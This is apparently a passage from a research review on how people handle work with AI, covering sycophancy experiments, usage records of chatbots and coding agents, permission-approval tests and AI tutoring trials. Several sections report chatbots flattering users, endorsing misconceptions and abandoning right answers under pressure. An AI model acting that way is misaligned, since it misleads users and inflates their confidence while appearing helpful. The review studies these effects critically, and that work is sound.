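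Designers could also build systems that respond when a user is unhappy, if the systems could detect it. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested methods of detecting dissatisfaction on 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. They scored each method by its average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying reply, averaged over stricter and looser settings. The best method scored 33%. Flagging messages at random would score about 18%, the share of all messages that followed such a reply.

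One small model scored nearly as high when given only the AI's reply (32%) as when given only the user's message (33%), so the user's words may have added little. Some dissatisfied messages were as short as "SHORTER" or just repeated the last request. Comparing each message with the previous one helped some methods in English but had no clear advantage in small samples of Polish, Spanish and Japanese. For now, users can probably notice their own irritation better than software can.

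### Flattery and certainty

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it agrees with users, praises them or avoids contradicting them when criticism would be more useful. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. The conversations also made people more inclined to think they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Disagreeable chatbots made views less extreme and less certain, but people considered them highly biased and the sycophantic ones unbiased.

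In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives. When the chatbot took their side, they became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. The Decoder reports that in the published version, with 2,405 people in three experiments, willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict fell by up to 28%. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made no difference. Stanford University (2026) reports that ordinary models endorsed the user 49% more often than humans did when asked for advice.

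It is tempting to conclude that people give in to a pleasant feeling, but sycophancy can mislead someone who feels nothing. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with a model of a perfectly logical learner. Suppose she sees the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks two rules equally likely: "even numbers increasing by two" and just "even numbers". She mentions the first to a chatbot, which offers 8-10-12 as another example. She then updates her belief in the usual way:

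new odds = old odds × (chance of the example under the first rule ÷ chance under the second)

If ten sequences fit the first rule and a hundred fit the second, a random example is ten times as likely to be 8-10-12 under the first. Her belief in that rule rises from 50% to 91%, and to 99% after another such example. But the chatbot chose the examples to match her guess, so they are no evidence for it. Her reasoning is sound except that she wrongly assumes the examples are random.

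Batista and Griffiths then ran the task with 557 people. Participants saw 2-4-6, followed by more sequences from a chatbot, and guessed the rule in each of three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers were even.

| What the chatbot did | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
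| Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about which sequences to show | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Behaved as usual | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one explicitly instructed to be sycophantic. People with the praising chatbot found the rule at least as often as people with the ordinary one, so the harm probably came from the examples rather than the compliments. More people dropped out of the random-sequence group, which may have exaggerated that group's lead.

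Rathje and colleagues likewise found that one-sided facts explained the effect on people's certainty, while validation explained their enjoyment. This weakens the case for treating over-confidence as a problem of emotional control, because a person could stay calm about praise and still be misled by a selective list of arguments. Feelings may still play a part, since Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed with a warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral one's.

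False agreement is also hard to notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to improve two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. When a misconception came up, students relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of exchanges with the first chatbot and 3% with the second, and they did significantly worse with the first. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. Because the chatbots differed in accuracy as well as agreeableness, the experiment shows that confirming errors does harm, but not that a friendly tone does.

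Many of the ChatGPT users whose comments appear in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found compliments at the start of a reply irritating. Such open praise is easier to spot than the more harmful kind of sycophancy, which someone who prides herself on seeing through compliments may still miss.

### When a flattering adviser still helps

Much of this research compares a chatbot instructed to flatter with one instructed not to. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more supportive.

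The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the person's leaning. But it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them without AI. With the more supportive chatbot, 77% of considerations favoured the person's leaning, and people barely moved closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

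People became more confident after talking to the ordinary chatbot, but they also became more accurate on tasks with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the extra confidence was justified. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people allow for the usual amount of flattery and are misled only when there is more than they expect. In support, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did.

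These findings can all be true, because a flattering adviser may be worse than a frank one but better than none. The decisions also differed, since few people care much about being right in an investment exercise, while someone describing a quarrel has usually taken a side. In the 30 decisions, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the amount of flattery did. Content also mattered more than manner in the experiment by Rathje and colleagues.

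In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policies, including a four-day working week, with one of four chatbots built on the same model. They found little effect on average certainty. In a separate test, they measured how often each chatbot gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one.

| Chatbot's instructions | Right answers under pressure | Discussions that changed the person's opinion | Discussions that lowered the person's confidence |
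|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 82% | 36% | 14% |
| None | 60% | 38% | 4% |
| Be supportive, with gentle criticism | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| Agree and validate | 9% | 39% | 10% |

Confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no reliable difference between the chatbots. The accurate chatbot was more likely than the one without instructions to lower people's confidence, but the overall differences in how often confidence fell just missed statistical significance. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails with feedback from one of the chatbots, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ reliably between chatbots either.

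People did, however, find the accurate chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and they trusted it less than the one without instructions. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it.

### An expert's five minutes

In *It took Claude two sentences to convince me I’d invented something new*, Tessa Forshaw (2026), a cognitive scientist at the Harvard Graduate School of Education, describes being taken in by praise from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. She was using Claude to develop a framework for teaching teams to work with AI, but it kept producing flat results. Frustrated, she sketched her idea on a Post-it note and uploaded a photograph. Claude's reply praised the design and claimed that nobody else in the field was serving both policy people and product designers with the same kit.

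She believed it for about five minutes, then wondered how Claude could know, since it had not surveyed the field. She concluded that the framework was not unique and needed more work. She had standing instructions for Claude to avoid sycophancy.

This single case shows that neither expertise nor an instruction against flattery protects a person every time. It doesn't show how often such episodes happen, or whether the instruction prevented others. Forshaw uses the story to argue for metacognition, and she is more likely to have remembered this episode than a time when she ignored a compliment.

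The story can also be read more hopefully than she reads it. She caught the error within minutes, before it did any harm she mentions. Her frustration was useful because it made her stop typing and try a different approach, while her pride briefly kept her from checking. A question about evidence ended the episode, and she could have asked it while still feeling pleased with herself.

### Motivation and fatigue

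Pleasant AI may make talking to other people less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found this effect in people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI. When people could choose, most picked the sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, participants found the more supportive chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. One possible reason for the difference is that people want more reassurance about a marriage than about a savings decision.

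An office worker who gets used to agreeable replies might similarly put off showing a draft to a demanding colleague. But the study was about friends, family and partners, so applying it to work is a guess.

Some of METR's programmers refused to do tasks without AI. Unaided work may have come to bore them, or they may have sensibly wanted to save time. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, give everyone the same short unaided task, and measure their interest and how long they persist. Asking people whether they miss the AI wouldn't be enough, because they could miss it for either reason.

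Fatigue from supervising AI is just as easy to misread, because someone exhausted after a day with five agents may simply have done more work. The engineers in the 2025 survey did resent the time they spent repairing bad output, and Bainbridge's account of monitoring suggests that watching an agent would tire people even when nothing went wrong. A fair test would hold hours and output constant and check whether tired supervisors miss more errors. Shorter shifts or fewer agents might then help more than any technique for coping with tiredness.

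### Techniques for managing reactions

Psychologists distinguish several ways of regulating emotion, two of which suit work with AI. Reappraisal means changing how one interprets an event. An engineer who gets a useless answer might replace "this thing is ignoring me" with "it hasn't seen the other file", a calmer thought that suggests what to do next. Observing one's reactions means noticing a feeling as it arises, without acting on it or arguing it away. The same engineer would notice a tightening in the chest and the urge to retype the request in capitals, then decide what to send.

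Lower expectations can have a similar effect to reappraisal. One engineer told Martinez Montes and Khojah that knowing how language models work made failures less frustrating, particularly on hard tasks. Here knowledge about AI helped manage an emotion, which again makes it hard to separate meta-emotional from metacognitive abilities.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Agent Interaction as a Neuroplastic Training Environment*, propose using disappointing AI results as practice in observation. They describe working with AI as a loop in which a person makes a request, judges the result and revises the request. They suggest that the user use the moment before reacting to a disappointing result, typically under a second, to notice the result, then the unpleasant feeling, then the habitual reaction starting, and only then revise the prompt. People could do this alone or configure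 an agent to remind them. Bandara and colleagues think the setting is ideal because failures are frequent and a bad picture does no harm.

They argue that each angry reaction strengthens a pathway in the brain, and that each time someone observes the reaction, the pathway weakens. The paper's stated contributions are an argument, a framework and a worked example about generating images, so it doesn't test this. Mindfulness-based therapy, which uses similar observation, has reduced relapse in people with recurrent depression, but that is very different from helping people write better prompts. Repeated failure also doesn't always make people angrier, since the engineers who had learned to expect less tended to become indifferent.

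By their own account, a frustrating session looks nearly the same from outside whether or not the user observes the frustration. If so, the practice wouldn't improve the work in that session. Any benefit would have to appear later, for instance as fewer wasted attempts or a calmer response to a manager's criticism, both of which researchers could measure.

Research on emotional intelligence has come closer to measuring results. *Bridging Minds and Machines* (Tsakalerou, Tynybayeva and Abil, 2025) studied marketing professionals and ranked six emotional competencies by how much they improved creative work from AI. Emotional expression came first, and adaptability made almost no difference. But expressing emotion in a prompt, for example by saying that an advertisement should feel wistful, is a way of specifying the task, and a writer can do it well while furious. Emotional regulation ranked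 lower, and clear prompts consistently ranked as the best strategy, so the study gives little support to the idea that calmer users get better results.

### Changing the tool or the user

The evidence favours improving the tool to reduce frustration. A tool's competence reduced frustration about three times as much as its warmth did, and engineers mostly complained about errors and misunderstandings that designers could reduce. Training could still help people recognise when to stop retrying, both to save time and to keep their temper.

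The choice is harder for sycophancy because companies have a reason to keep some of it. Bo and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had become too sycophantic. The company partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In Naveed and Fain's study, people scored the most accurate chatbot lowest, which suggests that such ratings are a poor guide. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024 among the 102 other models they tested, and no sign that people wanted more of it.

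Telling people to be on their guard looks weak, since so many of Bo and colleagues' students noticed nothing. Users may do better by changing what the AI gives them. In Naveed and Fain's test, written instructions to put accuracy first raised the share of right answers under pressure from 60% to 82%. Such instructions can fail, as Forshaw found, but they take only a minute to write. Users can also ask a question without revealing which answer they hope for, or request examples that would prove them wrong. The number task suggests that such examples could help, although people there didn't choose the examples themselves.

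Managing one's feelings may matter most when a user asks an AI for frank criticism, because the user then has to tolerate it, and many people will be tempted to switch back to a more agreeable chatbot. Researchers could give all participants a frank AI, teach half of them reappraisal, and check a month later who is still using it and whose work has improved.

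## Usage records and surveys of everyday work with AI

Usage records and surveys cover work that people chose for themselves, whereas in most experiments researchers choose the task and decide whether people use AI. AI companies and universities keep records of conversations, which another AI model can sort by what the user did. Survey researchers ask people how they use AI, so they can also learn about checking that happens away from the screen, as long as people remember and admit it.

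### Checking in ordinary conversations

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. It uses a list of 24 behaviours that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller drew up with Anthropic as signs of "AI fluency", meaning safe and effective work with AI. Only 11 of them are visible in a chat, including clarifying a goal, checking facts and questioning the model's reasoning. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, marked each of the 11 as present or absent in each conversation.

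Users refined or built on Claude's answers in 85.7% of the conversations. The share across all use is probably lower, because the sample included only conversations with several exchanges and so excluded those where the user copied the first answer and left.

Conversations with refinement were also 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning. Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation, but length alone could explain much of the difference. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of questioning Claude in any one message. The chance of doing so at least once is about 6% over two messages and 31% over twelve, a roughly fivefold difference with no change in the user's habits.

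The finding about polished outputs is harder to explain away. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. The table shows how users behaved differently in those conversations.

| Behaviour | Difference with an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
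| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the answer | +9.7 |
| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |

The three decreases are small. But people refined artifacts more often than other answers, so they probably had more messages in which to question them, yet they questioned them less. This fits the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging the answers.

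Polish may not be the cause, however. Anthropic points out that factual precision matters less for a screen design than for a legal analysis, and that people may test an artifact elsewhere. For example, someone might click a button in a new app to see if it works, and the chat would not show that check. To isolate the effect of polish, researchers would have to give people the same content as plain text or as a finished document.

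### Supervising a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking for any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping, and typically lasts 45 seconds.

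Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise rather than supervising less. They stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder interprets the same figures less favorably, writing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate of interruptions nearly doubled with experience, but about 91% of turns still passed without one. Many interruptions also weren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000, users stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If experienced users have the same reasons, they stop the agent to correct it in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed correction.

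Fewer interventions can also be the right response to a better tool. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate, as assessed by Claude, doubled on their hardest tasks. Claude also does part of the supervising, since it stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that experienced users are self-selected. Its users signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always let the agent run freely and 800 never do. If all 200 become heavy users but only 300 of the cautious 800 do, the share who let it run freely is 20% among new users and 40% among heavy users, even though nobody has changed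 their habits. This is plausible because approving every action is slow and may put cautious people off. Following the same users over time would show how much of the change is due to learning.

### Approving steps and approving plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many people approve single actions by reflex. The 97% approval rate isn't enough to show this, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous. Plans may also need changing more often than single actions, because they depend on what the user wants.

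Anthropic therefore tested people directly by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replacing one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% blocked it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because none of their own projects were at risk. But the decline is what Bainbridge's account of monitoring predicts, and the test was fairly realistic because the dangerous command interrupted a routine of safe requests.

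An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making that check the default for many users. Records from after that date will be weaker evidence of what users have learned, because many users will never have chosen how closely to supervise the AI.

People seem to make most of the larger decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This is close to the division suggested earlier for long tasks.

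### Does expertise help?

For the same sessions, Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions on average, compared with five for novices.

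Part of this gap comes from how Anthropic measured it. Anthropic counted success as verified if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. A user who tells Claude to run the tests therefore looks more expert and also produces evidence of success. A user whom Claude keeps correcting looks like a novice, and the corrections may also be a sign that the session is already going badly. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value and month, but this doesn't remove the overlap between its measures of expertise and success.

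The results by occupation avoid most of that problem. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Anthropic's explanation is that knowing the subject matters more than knowing how to program. Its example is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce, and notices when it mishandles an unusual month-end case. If this is right, some of what looks like skill with AI is knowledge of the subject, which would support the view that people's ability to supervise AI is specific to a field. The comparison still favours the non-programmers, since those who choose to use a coding agent are probably keener on technology than their colleagues and may pick easier programs to write.

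### Students and AI tutors

Teachers often design AI tutors to use hints and questions to lead students through a problem. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) checked whether students use them this way. They analysed 500 conversations containing 12,650 messages. Of the conversations, 400 came from optional tools that guided students, and 100 came from an unrestricted assistant in a computer-science course that encouraged students to use it for all their coursework. GPT-5 scored each exchange by whether the student was exploring an idea or looking for an answer.

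| Tool | Mainly seeking answers | Mixed | Mainly exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided tools | 66.5% | 18.0% | 15.5% |
| Unrestricted assistant | 92.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |

Students avoided hints by ignoring them (49.0%), rewording their question (20.8%) or demanding the answer (18.3%). These percentages are probably shares of the hints students avoided, not of all hints. The average resistance score was only about 0.23, on a scale where a student who ignored every hint would score 0.5 and one who always demanded the answer would score 1.

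Students resisted more when a tutor's guidance was stricter. Of two tutors that served the same biochemistry students, the one that gave answers when pressed had a resistance score of 0.16. The other, which gave only guiding questions until students showed that they understood, scored 0.33. However, students used the stricter tutor later in the semester, when they were busier, and almost 60% of its use fell in a single exam week. Students facing an exam may have good reason to want answers, so the timing could account for some of the resistance.

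Seeking answers isn't always a failure of metacognition. One of the guided tools quizzed students on past exam questions, and it had the lowest score for exploration because students were using it as intended. Kobler and colleagues conclude that how a course introduces a tool predicts behaviour better than students' preferences do. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they had no direct data on students' preferences, and the unrestricted assistant was used in a different subject, where asking for working code may be normal.

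Their checks on how the AI categorised conversations are useful for judging all of these studies. When GPT-5 read one exchange at a time, it put 72% of conversations in the same category (exploring, mixed or seeking answers) as a human rater. Two human raters agreed on 59%. When GPT-5 read whole conversations, it agreed with the human rater on only 19%. It was also poor at recognising homework, flagging 72% of conversations with the quiz tool as related to assignments when human raters flagged 7%. Anthropic's fluency study also had a model judge whole conversations, though on simpler yes-or-no questions. Staff hand-checked 200 conversations that their filter had excluded, which doesn't test how accurately the model recognised the behaviours in the rest.

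### Blind spots in the records

A lawyer who prints out Claude's draft and checks it by hand appears in the usage records as someone who accepted it. Anthropic acknowledges that 13 of its 24 behaviours take place outside the chat, and that these may matter most. The records also don't show whether most of the answers were right, so they can be used to measure how often people question AI, but not how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

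Nearly all the large-scale records come from Anthropic, which sells the product it studies. In its report on autonomy, the company argues against rules requiring people to approve every action, and it published its figures on permission requests in an article promoting an alternative to them. Anthropic has also published results unfavorable to its products, including the lower scrutiny of artifacts. But outsiders can't repeat the analyses. Even Anthropic's own researchers couldn't read the conversations in the autonomy study, for privacy reasons, and had to rely on Claude's classifications.

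### What workers say about their own thinking

The best-known survey on this subject is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, by Hao-Ping Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025). They collected 936 examples of using generative AI at work from 319 knowledge workers. For each example, participants reported whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made the thinking easier or harder. They also rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves.

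People who had more confidence in the AI for a task were less likely to report critical thinking. People who had more confidence in themselves were more likely to report it, and tended to find that evaluating and applying the AI's answers took more effort. This roughly matches Lee and Moray's theory.

The survey can't show that trust causes people to think less. Someone may trust AI to tidy up meeting notes because it does this well, and under the checking rule she then wouldn't need to check the result. People who think highly of their own competence may also like to describe themselves as critical thinkers. Koch uses the survey to argue that self-confidence helps when it comes from real evidence of competence and does harm when it comes from fluent AI output. The distinction is sensible, but we can't tell from a confidence rating where the confidence came from.

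Participants' own explanations are perhaps more useful than the correlations. Some hadn't realised that they needed to think critically, some were short of time or didn't see it as their job, and some couldn't improve the AI's answer in a field they didn't know. Only the first reason is clearly a lapse of metacognition. Lee and colleagues first showed participants examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an AI-written email. These would have helped people remember what they had done, but may also have suggested what a good answer looked like.

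### Looking more skilled than one is

A larger survey, from September 2026, asked 9,684 working adults in Europe and the Americas about their reputation. Use.AI, a company that sells access to several AI models, carried it out, and Mealha (2026) reports the results in *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are*.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI helped me complete work I couldn't have done independently | 64% |
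| AI made me appear more experienced than I am | 52% |
| AI helped me take on responsibilities I didn't yet feel qualified for | 43% |
| I have submitted AI-assisted work without mentioning it | 39% |
| I would struggle to do parts of my job without AI | 35% |
| I have accepted praise for work that AI substantially produced | 30% |
| I worry that my employer thinks I'm more capable than I am | 25% |
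| AI-assisted work contributed to my promotion | 19% |

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Mealha doesn't report how Use.AI found its respondents, and Use.AI sells AI, so it has an interest in telling people that AI makes them look experienced.

The pattern still seems to contradict the idea that people mistake AI's work for their own ability. Someone who says that AI makes her look more experienced than she is distinguishes between the two. So did the participants in the first law-school study by Fernandes and colleagues, who left their estimates of their unaided ability almost unchanged. But people can know that they couldn't have done the work alone without knowing whether it is any good. The 64% who used AI for such work may have little chance of catching an error in it. Ihor Herasymov, the head of Use.AI, told Mealha that the concern begins when people can't reliably recognise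 a wrong answer, but his survey didn't measure whether they could.

### Records and self-reports side by side

Other surveys ask about checking directly, and their results depend heavily on the wording. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports a poll by a company that makes a CV-writing tool, in which 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output. These results are compatible because the first includes anyone who has ever skipped checking, while the second is about how often people check.

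The next table compares answers like these with the records. Each row and column covers different people, so the table can only show whether the two kinds of evidence are compatible.

| Question | What people say | What records show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first answer good enough? | 24.6% of workers say AI works on the first try (Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026)) | Users refine the answer in 85.7% of longer conversations (Anthropic) |
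| Do people evaluate the output? | 66% have used some without evaluating it (Melbourne Business School) | Users question finished-looking work slightly less (Anthropic) |
| Who oversees AI more actively? | People with more confidence in themselves (Lee and colleagues) | Experienced users interrupt more but approve fewer steps (Anthropic) |
| What do students use it for? | 61% have concepts explained (The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*) | 66.5% to 92% of conversations mainly seek answers (Kobler and colleagues) |

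In the first two rows, people's reports roughly match the usage records. People say that AI often needs several attempts and admit to using output they haven't examined, and the records show both repeated attempts and plenty of unexamined output.

Much of the apparent clash in the last row may come from counting different things. The 61% comes from HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026), in which British students listed their uses of AI for assessed work. A student who asked for an explanation in one conversation and for answers in nine others would tick the box for explanations, but in a count of conversations, nine of her ten would be classed as seeking answers. Both results would be accurate, but the survey would give a teacher a much more favorable impression of how she studies.

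Self-reports and behaviour differ most clearly on confidence. Fortune reports a survey in which 90% of workers said they felt confident using AI, and half said they had spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. These two answers are just about compatible, because a person can be good with a tool that often fails. Widespread confidence is harder to reconcile with the testers who missed most of the dangerous commands, or with the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which participants overestimated their scores.

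Reports of time saved have the same weakness. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues found that 75% of digital workers thought AI made them more productive and saved them roughly 11 hours a week, but only 13% said their organisation was performing significantly better. The researchers attribute the gap to "botsitting", the extra work of making AI usable. Another possible explanation is that workers overestimate the hours saved, as programmers in METR's early 2025 study did.

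### Errors that nobody notices

Surveys on many subjects are less accurate because people misremember and want to look good. Surveys about judging AI output have the further problem that people can report only the errors they noticed. Suppose Dana and Eli each use 100 AI outputs, 10 of which contain an error. Dana finds eight of the errors and Eli finds two. Asked how often AI makes mistakes, Dana will say 8% and Eli 2%. Asked how many mistakes they have let through, both can truthfully answer that they know of none, although Dana missed two and Eli missed eight.

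Eli's experience also gives him more reason to trust the AI and feel confident about his own use of it, so a survey that measured skill by confidence could easily rank him above Dana. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) sorts its respondents partly by their capability with AI, and respondents like Eli would probably overrate theirs. In the Melbourne Business School survey, 56% of employees said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, but the other 44% include people who never found out about their mistakes as well as people who made none.

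Satisfaction is no better a guide. Kobler and colleagues applied their measures to 100 conversations from another collection, in which students had rated ChatGPT's replies during the conversation. Students were about equally satisfied whether they were exploring ideas or collecting answers (a correlation of −0.02). A sample of 100 could miss a weak relationship, but not a strong one.

Self-reports are more believable when they are embarrassing. Few people would falsely claim to have submitted unchecked work, so the 66% is more likely to be too low than too high. People can also describe checks that leave no record, such as phoning a colleague or looking up a figure in a book, but they are much less able to say whether those checks worked. To find out, researchers would have to collect a sample of finished work, ask the people who submitted it what they had checked, and have someone else look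 for the remaining errors.

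## Trials of teaching these skills

Moldoveanu and Siemens think people should learn interactional skills by studying their other subjects in conversation with AI. They compare higher education to a tennis academy whose students run, lift weights and swing a racket in front of a mirror, but don't play against anyone until they graduate. Graduates will work in dialogue with people and machines, so the two think students should learn that way from the start.

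In their design, a course is a list of skills to demonstrate, with no fixed series of lectures. An AI agent acts as tutor, teaching assistant and examiner. The student and the agent decide together whether to read further, take a quiz or have an open discussion. Teachers grade the transcript of the conversation, either alongside the resulting essay or program or instead of it, and they give good questions as much credit as good answers. A student interpreting a poem, for example, would earn credit for proposing several readings, looking for evidence in the text and revising a reading that the evidence contradicted.

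A 1984 paper by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom has encouraged interest in AI tutoring. It reported that the average student with a personal tutor outperformed 98% of students in ordinary classes. Personal tutors cost too much for most universities, and AI could make them affordable. But Bloom studied human tutors and measured how well students learned the subject. A student could learn statistics from an AI tutor without learning to notice its mistakes.

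The design can teach interactional skills only if students monitor their own thinking while they talk to the AI and get better at it by doing so. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), an analysis of students' prompts, offers some evidence that students do this monitoring. Some pasted in a draft and asked for a critique rather than a rewrite. Others stated their own interpretation and asked whether it was right, or reported which part they didn't understand. These students may already have had the habit, though, and most conversations in the records that Kobler and colleagues analysed were mainly attempts to get answers.

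*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026) concludes from earlier research on programming students that teachers shouldn't expect monitoring to develop on its own. It recommends, for example, asking students to explain why an answer is correct or to write tests for it. Grading students' chatbot transcripts might have a similar effect, but a student who knows the transcript will be graded could have a second chatbot write the probing questions.

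### Reasoning in groups first

Qadir and Khan tried a related approach in two engineering courses at Qatar University in autumn 2025. Each course spent two 50-minute sessions on it. Students first thought alone, then wrote questions in pairs. In groups of four or five, they sorted the questions into factual ones and ones that opened up further discussion. They consulted ChatGPT only after that, and they had to ask it for several perspectives on one of their questions.

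Next, each group drew a diagram with technical facts on the outside and ethical consequences at the core. A group studying the internet might start with the fact that central registries hand out addresses and end with who gains power from that. The groups then asked ChatGPT what their diagram had missed. Finally, each student wrote about how the group's thinking had changed after consulting the AI.

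Of the 183 students in the two courses, 140 filled in the questionnaire. Half preferred working in a group with AI, 29% using AI on their own, 16% studying alone and 4% working in a group without AI. In the signals course, 65% chose the group with AI, compared with 34% in the computer networks course, where students were used to a custom chatbot. Nine in ten students thought the timing of AI use mattered at least sometimes. The instructors also saw groups debating the AI's suggestions and identifying what it had added.

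Qadir and Khan didn't measure learning outcomes, although their abstract describes timing as "significantly affecting learning outcomes". They asked students for opinions about timing during the second of two sessions designed around it. They acknowledge that they had no control group and that enthusiasm for something new may have influenced the answers. They also didn't follow students up. They count managing frustration and over-confidence as part of interactional intelligence, but the activities they describe mostly exercised reasoning and discussion.

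One student commented that they had relied too much on AI for assignments before the midterm exam, and decided afterwards to do more of the work themselves and use AI more strategically. The student didn't give a reason. If the exam result prompted the change, it would fit the experiments in which people relied on AI more sensibly after learning how they had done.

### Practice that doesn't build skill

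Conversation with AI can also leave people less able to work alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the school trial that Koch cites, which compared three ways of practising mathematics. According to PsyPost, it ran in about fifty classrooms of a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor. According to Knowledge at Wharton, GPT Tutor included input from teachers and gave hints where GPT Base would give the answer. The abstract of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, another version of the paper, gives the main figures.

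| Compared with textbooks and notes | Practice with AI | Later work without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | Most of the harm disappeared |

GPT Tutor's safeguards protected students from most of the harm, but students who used it did far better in practice and no better on the exam. A teacher who judged it by the practice sessions would have greatly overrated it. Because GPT Tutor had both hints and teachers' input, the trial can't show which of them helped.

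The safeguards were also built into the tool. A student using ordinary ChatGPT at home would have to ask for hints and resist asking for answers. An exam without AI can't show whether GPT Tutor had taught anyone to do that. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that AI can support students' control of their own learning when it is strictly designed to withhold answers and focus on strategy and reflection.

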